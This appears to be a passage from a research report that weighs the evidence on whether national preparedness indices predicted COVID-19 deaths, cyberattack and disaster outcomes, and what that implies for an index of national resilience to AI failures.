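Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, expected countries with high scores to detect their first case sooner and have fewer deaths. By July 2020 the opposite seemed true of deaths. Reported deaths per million had a correlation of 0.31 with the GHS Index and 0.37 with the Joint External Evaluation, so countries with better scores had tended to report more deaths. The two sets of scores had high convergent validity, with a correlation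 of 0.82 between them, but failed their first test of predictive validity.

Part of the explanation is that a death enters the statistics only if someone tests the patient, records the cause and passes the record on. Good laboratories and registers make this more likely, and they also raise a country's preparedness score. If two countries each lose 1,000 people, and one records 750 deaths while the other records 90, the first will appear to have had about eight times as many deaths. (Databases of AI incidents have the same weakness.) Age also explains part of the pattern, because countries with high scores tend to have old populations, and about 80% of the people who died of COVID-19 were 60 or older.

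The result also depended on when a study ended, because death counts up to the summer of 2020 partly reflected where the virus had arrived first. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared GHS scores with deaths per person in the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic and had disappeared by the end of 2020. By July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have fewer deaths per person.

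Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these influences in 85 countries in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*. They measured severity as the ratio of deaths to recoveries, so that a country would not appear to fare worse merely because its people travel and mix more. In simple correlations, higher GHS scores still went with greater severity. When they analyzed many factors together, an older population was by far the most important predictor of severity and an early start to the epidemic also mattered, while the apparent harm from preparedness shrank to almost nothing. They also examined excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. Countries with higher GHS scores had fewer excess deaths that were not attributed to COVID-19, as one would expect if they were better at identifying the disease.

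All this removed the reason to think that preparedness did harm. It was not yet evidence that preparedness helped.

### Trust and corruption in 177 countries

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), published in the *Lancet*, reported the most influential negative result. It distinguished between two ways a country can fail, by letting the virus spread or by losing an unusually large share of the people who catch it. It used estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington.

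They then adjusted the figures for things a government could not easily change. For infections, these included the season, altitude, population density and income. For the share of infected people who died, they included age, income, body weight and air pollution. Age alone explained about 47% of the differences between countries in that share. They then compared the adjusted figures with 28 indicators, one at a time, and set a strict threshold for significance because so many comparisons would otherwise produce false positives.

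Neither the GHS Index nor the Joint External Evaluation had a meaningful association with infections or with the share of infected people who died. The same was true of their separate scores for prevention, detection and response. Two measures of general state capacity, the World Bank's government effectiveness score and a measure of state fragility, were also not statistically significant.

Countries had significantly fewer infections if people trusted the government, if they trusted each other, or if there was less corruption. Assuming that trust was the cause, Bollyky and colleagues estimated that the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and 40.3% fewer if every country had at least as much trust in other people. Trust may reduce infections because people follow distancing rules and accept vaccines more readily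 when they believe officials and expect their neighbours to do the same. Among middle- and high-income countries, where vaccines were easier to get, those with more trust had higher vaccination rates.

Trust may not have been the cause. Low trust in other people tends to occur alongside corruption and income inequality, so it may be a proxy for them. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after seeing how their government had handled the virus. Trust also had no clear association with the share of infected people who died.

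The null results also call for caution because the statistical method can understate an index's effect. Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income from the infection and fatality figures, but not from the indices they compared with those figures. If an index has a correlation of ρ with income, and income is the only factor removed, this shrinks the index's estimated effect to 1 − ρ² of its true size. For an index as closely tied to income as Hanson and Sigman's Capacity score, which has a correlation of 0.79, the estimate would be only 38% of the true effect. A real benefit from government effectiveness could therefore have missed the strict threshold.

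### What changed when researchers adjusted for age

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion about preparedness. They used IHME's estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021. For each country they calculated a comparative mortality ratio (CMR), which divides the excess deaths that occurred by the number that would have occurred if people of each age had died at American rates:

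CMR_c = excess deaths_c / Σ_i (u_i × p_ic)

Here u_i is the COVID-19 death rate in age group i in the United States, p_ic is the number of people of that age in country c, and Σ_i sums over the age groups. Suppose the American rate is 0.5 per 1,000 for people under 60 and 10 per 1,000 for everyone else. Two countries each have 10 million people and 20,000 excess deaths. The younger country has 1 million people aged 60 or over, so it would have 14,500 deaths at American rates, and its ratio of excess deaths to predicted deaths is 1.38. The older country has 3 million people in that age group, so it would have 33,500 deaths, and its ratio is 0.60. Both countries have the same excess death rate per person, but the older country did much better given the age of its population.

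Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the GHS Index and excess deaths per person was +0.11, which was too weak to distinguish from zero. After it, the correlation was −0.39. Both figures use excess deaths, so the change came from adjusting for age, not from better counting of deaths. With income held constant, the ratio was 0.21 lower for each additional five points on the index, compared with a worldwide average ratio of 1.79.

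Some parts of the index predicted COVID-19 deaths far better than others. In the table, a negative number means that countries with better scores had fewer deaths, adjusted for the age of their populations.

| Part of the GHS Index | Correlation with the mortality ratio | Change in the ratio per five points, with income held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | −0.21 |
| Risk environment (whole category) | −0.59 | −0.30 |
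| Communications infrastructure | −0.40 | −0.17 |
| **Whole index** | −0.39 | −0.21 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 | −0.08 |
| Response (whole category) | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Detection (whole category) | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Trust in the government's health advice | −0.15 | +0.01 (range includes zero) |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | −0.11 (range includes zero) |
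| Emergency response operation | −0.03 | −0.06 (range includes zero) |

A general rating of how well a government makes and carries out policy was the best single predictor of deaths, while two indicators designed specifically for emergencies predicted almost nothing. But the table is not enough evidence to conclude that an AI index should rate the government and ignore its drills.

The exercise indicator records whether public documents show that a country exercises its plans, which is a poor guide to how well its officials performed. Exercise scores also varied only a little over half as much as planning scores, judging by the slopes and correlations that Ledesma and colleagues report, and a narrow spread weakens a correlation even if exercises help. Sampling error alone would allow a correlation from about −0.26 to +0.03. An indicator that recorded how long a team took to respond in an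 exercise might predict outcomes much better, but nobody had such data for 183 countries.

Government effectiveness, by contrast, is too general a measure to give a minister much guidance on what to do next, even though countries with more effective governments had fewer deaths.

The results on trust are also more mixed than those of Bollyky and colleagues. Public confidence in government was associated with fewer deaths even after adjusting for income, but trust in the government's health advice was not, although it seems closer to the mechanism they proposed. Trust probably matters most when a response depends on millions of people changing their behaviour. It might matter less if officials had to disconnect a faulty AI agent from a country's hospitals, because they would need the cooperation of some hospital managers and the developer rather than the public. It would matter more if they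 had to persuade people to stop using a popular chatbot.

The United States shows how far performance can fall short of capacity. It had the highest GHS score in the world, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries had lower mortality ratios. It ranked only 30th among them for its risk environment. Ledesma and colleagues blame differing state strategies, early rules that delayed the use of diagnostic tests, and mixed messages to the public. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, overstates this failure when it cites American death rates more than twice the global average as evidence against preparedness scores. That comparison does not adjust for the age of the American population. By Ledesma and colleagues' age-adjusted measure, the world lost 79% more people than it would have at American death rates.

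### How much the reversal depends on the data

When Ledesma and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other sets of excess death estimates, from WHO and *The Economist*, they no longer found an association between the GHS Index and mortality. With income held constant, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.07 higher in the WHO data and 0.01 higher in *The Economist*'s, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Only the risk environment category was still associated with fewer deaths.

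The three sources differ so much because many countries don't register most deaths. For almost all of sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia, the sources use statistical models to estimate excess deaths from other facts about each country. In countries with GHS scores below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that WHO and *The Economist* rely too heavily on officially reported deaths, and they cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. They may be right, but a model that estimates missing deaths from facts such as a country's wealth or the quality of its health care will tend to assign more deaths to places with weak institutions. An index that measures the same institutions will then appear to predict those deaths. Without better records, it is hard to tell how much of the correlation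 comes from this effect.

The age adjustment could also overcorrect. Ledesma and colleagues note some evidence that the risk of death rises more steeply with age in rich countries than elsewhere. If so, American rates predict too few deaths in young, poor countries, which makes the ratios there look worse than they should. The team tried 21 other countries as the standard and got nearly identical ratios. But all 21 are in Europe, North America or Northeast Asia, so the check provides little evidence about the countries where the problem would arise.

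Most of the analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, which its makers compiled during the pandemic, so those scores were not a forecast. The 2019 scores, however, gave nearly the same results. Three of the eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index, though the team published the results that went against it.

Wealth is harder to adjust for. Members of Bollyky's team argued in 2024 that assessments of this kind must account for national income properly, and the two teams exchanged letters about it. The 2023 study describes its control only as GDP per person. An extra $5,000 a year makes far more difference to a country with an average income of $2,000 than to one with $60,000. A straight-line adjustment ignores this, so it can attribute part of the benefit of being rich to the index. That benefit appears to be considerable. *Covid-19 related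 excess mortality* (2026) plots age-adjusted excess deaths against the logarithm of income, which does allow for the difference, and finds that richer countries had clearly fewer excess deaths.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) covers 59 countries with good death records, which makes it better evidence than any correlation that depends on modelled deaths. Countries with higher GHS scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, and the association faded in later years. But within groups of countries at similar income levels, most of the associations were not statistically significant. Each group contained few countries, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the result is little help in comparing two rich countries.

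Bollyky and colleagues and Ledesma and colleagues both relied on IHME's estimates, so the choice of modeller can't explain why they disagree. They more likely disagree because one team studied infections and fatality rates separately while the other studied total deaths, and because they handled income differently. Better-prepared countries probably had somewhat fewer deaths in the first two years. It remains unsettled how much of that was due to preparedness and how much to wealth and good government.

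### Better-prepared countries also counted better

Countries with higher preparedness scores tended to report more COVID-19 deaths, and the early explanation was that they recorded a larger share of the deaths that occurred. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* by dividing reported cases and deaths by IHME's estimates of the true totals. Official figures captured 28% of infections and 75% of deaths in high-income countries, compared with less than 0.5% of infections and 9% of deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. With income held constant, a 10% higher GHS score was associated with 15% more complete infection data and 11% more complete death data.

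They then replaced the reported figures with the estimated totals and adjusted deaths for age. After these changes, a 10% higher score was associated with a death rate about 16% lower 100 days into a country's epidemic and about 10% lower after 300 days, though the second figure was barely distinguishable from zero. A larger early effect would make sense, since governments have to start with what they prepared in advance and can improvise later.

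Scores from the Joint External Evaluation were more strongly associated with death rates than those from the GHS Index. After 300 days, a 10% higher detection score on the evaluation was associated with a 27% lower death rate, compared with 4% lower for the GHS Index's detection category. This may be because experts who visit a country and question its officials learn more than researchers who read its documents, which would be an argument for including visits in an AI index too. But the comparison is loose, because only countries that volunteered have been evaluated and a 10% difference may not mean the same thing on both scales.

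These findings depend on the same modelled deaths. If IHME's estimates are too high for countries with low scores, those countries' records will look less complete than they are. When Ledesma and colleagues compared excess deaths with reported deaths instead, the association with the GHS Index again appeared only in IHME's data. The index also did not predict how many tests countries carried out, a measure that requires no modelling. Among high-income countries, the index had almost no association with how fully they recorded deaths.

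### Why islands were different

Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, argue that earlier studies grouped islands with other jurisdictions even though their pandemics were quite different. They analysed 47 islands and 142 other jurisdictions separately, using the 2019 scores and age-adjusted excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, and controlled for income and corruption.

Outside the islands, higher scores were clearly associated with fewer deaths. For a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, the model predicts 26.7 fewer if its GHS score is ten points higher. The predicted reduction rises to about 57 for a place with 300 excess deaths per 100,000, because the model uses the cube root of mortality. The model explains 48% of the variation in excess deaths, but that figure reflects income and corruption as well as the index. The death data come from the Global Burden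 of Disease study, which IHME coordinates, so this analysis is not an independent check on Ledesma and colleagues' result.

Preparedness scores had no detectable relationship with excess deaths among islands. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere. The gap is large, even though the islands are a mixed group that includes Britain and Indonesia as well as New Zealand. Many islands had closed their borders, and in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025), Boyd and colleagues found that islands that kept strict closures for longer had lower excess mortality.

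Keeping the virus out did more for these islands than the capacities that the GHS Index emphasises. A country whose hospitals never installed a failing AI agent would similarly have avoided exposure, so researchers testing an AI index need to record which countries were exposed. Otherwise they could wrongly conclude that cyber agencies make no difference, because unexposed countries without one did just as well.

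### Whether prediction is a fair test

After the early studies, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, called for a fundamental reassessment of how to measure preparedness, with measures closer to "operational capacities in real-world stress situations". Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, reply that the critics have misunderstood what the scores are for. WHO uses its self-assessment to hold governments to a treaty, and the Joint External Evaluation finds gaps that a government can fix with help from donors. They say neither is a forecast, and the capacities they measure are necessary but not sufficient for a good response.

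Stoto and colleagues also doubt that cumulative deaths are a good measure of success. A country may do well before vaccines arrive and badly afterwards, or keep deaths down while doing terrible harm to schools and businesses, and a single total hides this. Political leadership and trust affect whether a government uses its capacities, but they don't belong in a treaty scorecard because countries can't hold one another accountable for having good leaders. Stoto and colleagues welcome Ledesma and colleagues' finding on the risk environment as a sign that the GHS Index captures some of this social capital. They slightly overstate the finding by saying that it controls for the other five categories. Ledesma and colleagues tested each category separately, so the strong result for the risk environment may be partly due to its overlap with the others.

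The defence works well for the Joint External Evaluation. Bollyky and colleagues accept that WHO did not design it for comparing countries. The overall score they tested comes from a separate project, Prevent Epidemics, which combines the evaluation's ratings. A health ministry that learns it has no laboratory able to identify a dangerous virus can act on that, whether or not the total score predicts outcomes.

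It works less well for the GHS Index, which gives every country an overall score and rank. Its producers have also used prediction as evidence when the results were favourable. The GHS Index website presented the 2023 study as showing that most countries with strong capacities had lower mortality. Anyone who accepts that as evidence for the index must also count the null results with WHO's data against it.

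Researchers can test even the modest claim that these capacities are necessary. If a capacity is necessary, countries without it should do badly, even if results vary among countries that have it. Bollyky and colleagues name Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as countries with low scores that had few infections and low fatality rates. The last two count as islands under Boyd and colleagues' definition, and Burundi is in a region where most of the figures come from models, so the three are weak counterexamples. But they show that a list of gaps also rests on the assumption that closing a gap will improve the response. Researchers therefore need to test each item on the list, even if nobody combines the items into a score.

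Stoto and colleagues' defence doesn't help an AI developer who needs a forecast to decide whether to relax a model's safeguards in a particular country. Researchers still disagree about whether the GHS Index would have supported such a forecast for COVID-19, even with data from more than 180 countries.

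## What cyberattacks and natural disasters add to the evidence

In Ledesma and colleagues' analysis, the best predictor of COVID-19's death toll was a general rating of government, but COVID-19 was a single event. If that reflects a wider pattern, it should also appear in other emergencies. Cyberattacks resemble AI failures because they spread quickly and mostly affect systems that private companies own. Natural disasters have less in common with AI failures, but they happen so often that researchers can compare decades of them.

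### What the cybersecurity indices record

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, launched its Global Cybersecurity Index in 2015. The ITU sends governments a questionnaire about their laws, technical measures, organisation, training and international cooperation, and uses public documents to fill the gaps. The e-Governance Academy in Estonia publishes the National Cyber Security Index (NCSI), which has 49 indicators and relies entirely on public evidence. Lani's *Building cyber resilience* reports that the NCSI now covers 154 countries.

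*Cybersecurity Capacity Building*, by Creese, Dutton and colleagues, describes reviews under Oxford's Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model (CMM). A small team usually spends three or four days in a country and holds about ten group discussions with officials, police, companies and civil society. The team then rates more than fifty aspects of cybersecurity from 1 (start-up) to 5 (dynamic). The part most relevant here is incident response and crisis management, which the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM)* (2021) includes. The government has to agree to the ratings, which can delay a review by up to a year and gives officials a chance to argue for higher marks. In the 73 countries that Creese and colleagues studied, the average rating was 1.67. For 31 of them, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, the ratings came from questionnaires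 instead of visits.

In the OECD report *New perspectives on measuring cybersecurity*, Lange, Lesher and Benoit (2024) warn that indices based on surveys and documents mostly record whether a law or agency exists. They compare this to knowing that someone owns exercise equipment but not whether they use it. A government that cares about its rank can also adopt the recommended policies on paper without putting them into practice. Average scores on the ITU index have risen since the previous edition (ITU, 2024), but the scores alone can't show how much of the rise reflects better security.

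The ITU index also barely distinguishes between rich countries. In the 2020 edition, the middle half of the world's countries scored between 17.1 and 88.8 out of 100, but the 38 OECD members averaged 91.2. Like government effectiveness scores, the index is therefore least informative about the countries where most advanced AI is developed. The NCSI separates OECD members somewhat better, although the two indices correlate at 0.85 across all countries. The CMM's correlation with the ITU index is lower, at 0.67, so visiting a country may reveal things that a questionnaire misses.

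### Cybersecurity scores and malware

Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues (2016) carried out one of the largest tests of the ITU index in *National-level risk assessment*. They used data that a Microsoft malware-removal tool collected from more than 100 million Windows computers between June and September 2014. Among the roughly 10% of computers with no working antivirus program, the share that had been infected ranged across countries from 1.4% in the Åland Islands to 64% in Ethiopia.

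Across 154 countries, the ITU score had a correlation of −0.38 with the infection rate, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower infection rates. The association disappeared when the researchers controlled for schooling, internet quality, the size of the economy and the share of computers with antivirus protection. In that analysis, which covered only the 50 countries with complete data, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with an infection rate only 0.02 standard deviations higher. Antivirus use was the strongest predictor, at −0.65. The infection data covered only computers without antivirus protection, so their owners may have benefited from other people's use of it, much as unvaccinated people benefit when others are vaccinated.

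This doesn't prove that national cybersecurity policies are useless, because if a policy works by persuading people to install antivirus software, controlling for antivirus use removes that benefit from the results. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues raise this possibility. When they analysed groups of countries separately, they also found that higher ITU scores went with fewer infections in developed countries and in developing countries, but not in the countries in between. The result for developing countries is fragile, because it rests on at most 24 countries and six predictors. The simple correlation in that group was only −0.23, which is too weak to distinguish from zero.

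Creese and colleagues tested the CMM while controlling for income per person, the number of internet users and the share of the population online. In a country one full stage higher on the scale, the share of software that was unlicensed was 18 percentage points lower. The average share was 69% in the 40 countries with data. A full stage is a big difference, because 58 of the 73 countries scored below 2. Unlicensed copies may not receive security updates, so piracy can make computers less safe. But piracy also depends on how strictly a country enforces copyright, and earlier studies disagree about whether piracy predicts malware after controlling for income.

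The CMM's association with malware was much less certain. Creese and colleagues measured malware by the share of computers with Microsoft security products that had encountered it, which averaged 23% across 41 countries. Each extra stage on the CMM was associated with a rate 5 percentage points lower, but the margin of error runs from about 15 points lower to 5 points higher. The CMM score had a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of income in these countries. Only about 28% of the variation in the score was therefore independent of income, too little for such a small sample to reveal a modest benefit. *Cyber Security Capacity*, an earlier study of about 120 countries by Dutton, Creese and colleagues, linked greater capacity to fewer malware problems. But it measured capacity indirectly, and the later study doesn't confirm its result.

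Both tests compare countries over one period and don't follow the same countries as their scores change. They also don't test whether scores predict later outcomes, because the infection data are from the same year as the ITU scores and some of the CMM reviews took place after the malware data were collected. There seems to be no comparable test of the NCSI. *Innovation and cybersecurity resilience in Central and Eastern Europe* (2025) does follow countries over time, but it treats the ITU score as the outcome, so it can't show whether the score predicts anything.

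*The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance* (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, used a stronger design. It compared industries as well as countries, with data on more than 10,000 publicly disclosed incidents. If national cybersecurity measures work, they should help industries that are highly exposed to attacks more than others. This comparison can remove the effects of anything that affects all of a country's industries equally, such as a recession. The study found that, for a given level of exposure, industries grew faster in countries with higher ITU scores.

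That is the best evidence for the ITU index, but good government might also help digital industries more than others, in which case the method would overstate the effect of cybersecurity. Economic growth is also an indirect measure of how well a country handles an emergency. So is a malware infection rate, which mostly reflects everyday precautions. None of these studies measures how long a country took to detect an attack, stop it or restore services.

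### Why attacks are hard to count and compare

The duration and economic cost of an attack would be more useful outcomes to measure. In 2022, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, crippled more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica. The attack lasted nearly two months and cost an estimated 2.4% of annual GDP (Vergara Cobos, 2024, *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*). If researchers had figures like these for similar attacks in a hundred countries, they could test whether countries with high scores had shorter disruptions. But Vergara Cobos estimates that over 40% of incidents go unreported, even after a search of millions of news articles in 98 languages.

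Even countries with mandatory reporting have incomplete records. In *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali (2026) used freedom of information requests to count the incidents that British providers of essential services had reported in 2024. He found 30 cybersecurity incidents, while the National Cyber Security Centre recorded 89 that it considered significant or highly significant. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the centre's count isn't limited to essential services and the regulations only cover incidents that seriously disrupt a service. That threshold is itself a problem, because a provider might not have to report an attack in which someone quietly copied or altered records. Every reportable attack on English healthcare in 2024 was ransomware, which is easy to notice.

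Unlike viruses or storms, attackers also choose their targets. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *The richer a country, the more ransomware victims it has* reports a strong correlation between a country's GDP and its number of ransomware victims, based on more than 14,000 cases. Part of the correlation reflects size, because a larger economy has more companies to attack. But rich countries are also more attractive to criminals. Vergara Cobos reports that about 80% of disclosed incidents in high-income countries had a financial motive, compared with 41% in developing countries, where political motives were more common.

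In Russia and Israel, the monthly number of cyber incidents also rises and falls with the number of conflict events in the news, according to *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026). A country's losses could therefore increase sharply without any change in its defences. AI failures don't always involve an attacker, so some of this variation would disappear. But exposure would still vary, because rich countries will probably use AI agents in more places. A country with excellent cyber agencies could have more AI failures than one with few computers, and still handle each failure better.

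### Income, institutions and deaths from disasters

Research on disasters has produced more consistent results. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many natural disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths, plausibly because they can more easily afford safer buildings, better warnings and better hospitals. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

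Later research supports this. *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Costa, 2012) summarises studies that found fewer casualties in countries with higher incomes, less inequality, less corruption and more democracy. These qualities tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Still, the findings on corruption and institutions suggest that good government provides some protection beyond the effect of higher income.

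The pattern reverses when researchers measure economic losses instead of deaths. *Understanding human vulnerability to climate change* (Birkmann, Jamshed and colleagues, 2022) found that economic losses per disaster tend to be higher in the least vulnerable countries, because these countries have more valuable property to lose. Poor countries also record their losses less completely. Testing an AI index against financial losses could therefore make a strong government look like a disadvantage.

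### INFORM and the capacity to cope

The INFORM Risk Index is a joint project of UN agencies, the European Commission and other organisations. It rates the risk that a country will have a humanitarian crisis or disaster that overwhelms its ability to respond. INFORM (2020) describes its purpose as giving these organisations a shared analysis so that they can plan and coordinate better. It gives each country three component scores from 0 to 10 and combines them:

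Risk = ∛(hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)

Hazard and exposure covers how likely dangerous events are and how many people they could affect. Vulnerability covers poverty, inequality and groups such as refugees and undernourished people. Coping capacity covers the resources and systems available for responding immediately after a shock.

Suppose a country scores 8 for hazard and exposure, 6 for vulnerability and 4 for lack of coping capacity. Its risk is the cube root of 192, or 5.8. If it halves its lack of coping capacity to 2, its risk falls to 4.6. Halving any of the three scores reduces risk by about 21%. If any score is zero, so is the risk, which makes sense for exposure, since a hazard can't harm a country it never reaches.

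Most indicators of coping capacity measure general development. Birkmann and colleagues list 13 of them, including government effectiveness, corruption, literacy, electricity, mobile phones, roads, doctors and measles vaccination. Only one, a government's own report on its progress in reducing disaster risk, is specifically about disasters. A country could therefore score well without having rehearsed an emergency plan.

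Birkmann and colleagues tested the index against floods, storms and droughts from 2010 to 2019. They combined vulnerability and lack of coping capacity into one score. Its correlation with deaths per event was 0.27, so it accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. The most vulnerable group of countries still had 24 times as many deaths per event as the least vulnerable group. Both results can hold because a few very deadly disasters can raise a group's average, even if the score is a poor predictor of deaths in most individual countries, and Somalia was an extreme outlier.

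The test has several other weaknesses:

- The scores are from 2019, so they came after most of the disasters they were supposed to predict.
- One of the vulnerability indicators is the share of people affected by natural disasters in the previous three years, so the score partly contains the outcome.
- The correlation doesn't account for how severe each disaster was. Birkmann and colleagues mention research on Hurricane Sandy suggesting that exposure and the features of a particular storm can matter much more than social vulnerability.

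They also didn't control for income, which could explain most of the result. For example, suppose the INFORM score has a correlation of −0.8 with income and income has a correlation of −0.3 with deaths per event. With income held constant, the correlation between the score and deaths would fall from 0.27 to

(0.274 − 0.8 × 0.3) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.3²)) = 0.06

If income had a correlation of only −0.2 with deaths, 0.19 would remain. These inputs are hypothetical, but they show that the published figure is compatible with either a modest benefit or almost none.

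Birkmann and colleagues did not test coping capacity separately, but they compared maps of vulnerability with and without it and found no major difference in which countries were most vulnerable. This suggests that the coping score adds little information to the poverty measures, at least for those countries. The 13 indicators are closely correlated, but that would be expected if they all reflected national wealth.

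The European Commission's Joint Research Centre carried out a statistical audit of the index and found that it adequately represents most of its underlying data (JRC, 2024). The centre also helped to develop the index, though a separate team did the audit. The finding is about how the indicators fit together, so it is not evidence that countries with better coping scores actually cope better.

### Which predictors recur

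The studies use different outcomes and methods, so the table below compares only the direction of their results.

| Predictor | COVID-19 | Cyberattacks | Natural disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | Fewer deaths after adjusting for age | Less malware, but more ransomware victims | Fewer deaths, but larger financial losses |
| Quality of government | Fewer deaths in one major study, no clear association in another | Institutional stability helped to predict malware rates | Fewer deaths |
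| Low corruption | Fewer infections | No direct test | Fewer casualties |
| Preparedness for the specific hazard | Disputed | Less piracy, but no consistent association with malware | No separate test of INFORM's coping score |

Income and the quality of government are the only predictors with some support for all three hazards. The cyber evidence on government is thin. It comes from a Microsoft study, described by Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues, that predicted malware rates from 11 factors related to digital access, economic development and institutional stability. Corruption has support for two hazards. Other predictors, such as trust between people in the pandemic and antivirus use in the malware data, have appeared for only one. They may matter only for that hazard, or nobody may have tested them for the others.

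The evidence is much less certain once income is held constant. The CMM still predicted piracy but not malware. The ITU index stopped predicting malware worldwide when researchers added several controls, although these included total GDP rather than income per person. For COVID-19, the measured benefit of preparedness depended on which estimates of excess deaths researchers used. General government quality seems to have a modest effect of its own, while the evidence for preparedness scores seems weaker and less consistent. This is not a good reason for a government to stop preparing, because the scores may be poor measures of preparedness.

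The recurring predictors are also the hardest to change. A health ministry can't substantially raise national income before the next AI failure, and improving the whole civil service would take years.

### What an earthquake does not test

A measure that predicts earthquake deaths perfectly might still be a poor predictor of how a country would respond to a fast software failure. Most earthquake victims die when buildings collapse, so the death toll depends heavily on whether officials enforced building standards years earlier, as well as on the earthquake's strength and how many people lived nearby. Responders can't stop an earthquake, though rescue teams and hospitals can save some of the injured.

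A failing AI agent can do more damage every hour until someone stops it. It may also look normal at first, whereas a major earthquake is obvious to everyone in the city it hits. In the hospital example, the country that detected a fast-growing fault three days later than the other suffered about eight times the harm. Comparing earthquake deaths can't reveal such a difference between countries, because earthquakes barely test the ability to detect a hidden problem and don't test the ability to contain one at all. Epidemics are a better comparison because they also spread and can go unnoticed.

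After an earthquake, undamaged regions can send doctors, engineers and equipment. A software fault can hit every region at once, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024, and leave no unaffected region to help. Countries with frequent earthquakes also learn from repeated experience, while the first serious failure of a new AI system may be unlike anything officials have practised.

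A government can usually send its own crews to clear a road after a disaster, but it may have to wait for a foreign developer to repair an AI model. If the developer releases one repair for everyone, a weak state and a strong state could recover at nearly the same time. Any difference in their recovery times would depend on how quickly each could disconnect the AI agent, install the repair and check the damaged records.

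Disaster research is probably more useful for the recovery stage. A hospital that has lost its computer systems needs extra staff, money and a way to keep treating patients, much as it would after a flood. General coping capacity could therefore help predict how long restoration takes, but the disaster studies mostly measured deaths and losses, not how long services took to return.

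## What existing AI readiness and resilience indices measure

Many organisations now score countries on AI, but nearly all measure how well a country can adopt the technology or how fully it has regulated it. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, by Gandhi and colleagues, comes closest to measuring how a country would cope with harm from AI. Like INFORM, it borrows the idea of coping capacity from disaster research.

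### How the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework works

Gandhi and colleagues sort their indicators into three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the people and systems available immediately after a shock, such as emergency services. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce risk over several years, such as training more security specialists or requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

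Vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. A country with spare hospital beds is both less vulnerable to a biological attack and better able to cope with one. Gandhi and colleagues considered separating the two by defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if a society did not respond at all, but decided this would be too hard to measure. Anyone who later adds the categories together could therefore count the same strength twice.

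The prototype covers two risks, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues chose them because an international review of AI safety had highlighted both, and because AI developers already set thresholds for the abilities involved. Both risks involve deliberate misuse of an AI system, so the prototype does not cover the hospital failure, in which nobody intends harm.

State capacity appears only as a background vulnerability indicator, alongside economic development and "democracy and peace". The suggested measures are tax revenue as a share of GDP, control of territory, and the skills and impartiality of public officials. This role is small for a factor that had at least some support as a predictor in pandemics, cyberattacks and natural disasters. It is also odd to treat state capacity as background, because public officials carry out much of the response. But state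 capacity is so closely tied to national income that including it in all three categories could turn each into a ranking of wealth. Keeping it in one category at least lets readers see how much it contributes.

### What the Australian trial found

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. For health security, they could use the detailed scores in the GHS Index. They found no cybersecurity index with useful data at that level, so they combined government reports, surveys and rough substitutes. For example, they estimated the number of cybersecurity professionals using Australia's 1.8 million GitHub developers, most of whom presumably don't work in cybersecurity. The prototype also includes how widely organisations install security updates, which would matter in the hospital example, but the trial has no figure for it. One entry is a grade of B−, apparently given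 by the AI model Claude, for how Australia's health response plan compares with a NATO standard.

Several of Australia's good scores conflict with more specific evidence. The ITU puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of government entities met the required security practices in 2024. Australia also scores 100% for its epidemiology workforce, a score that requires just one field epidemiologist per 200,000 people. Yet only two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had trained for a chemical or biological attack in the previous year, and the defence force's health command had not run a course on the subject since 2012. These specific findings would be more useful to a minister than the scores, but they come from one-off studies that few other countries will have.

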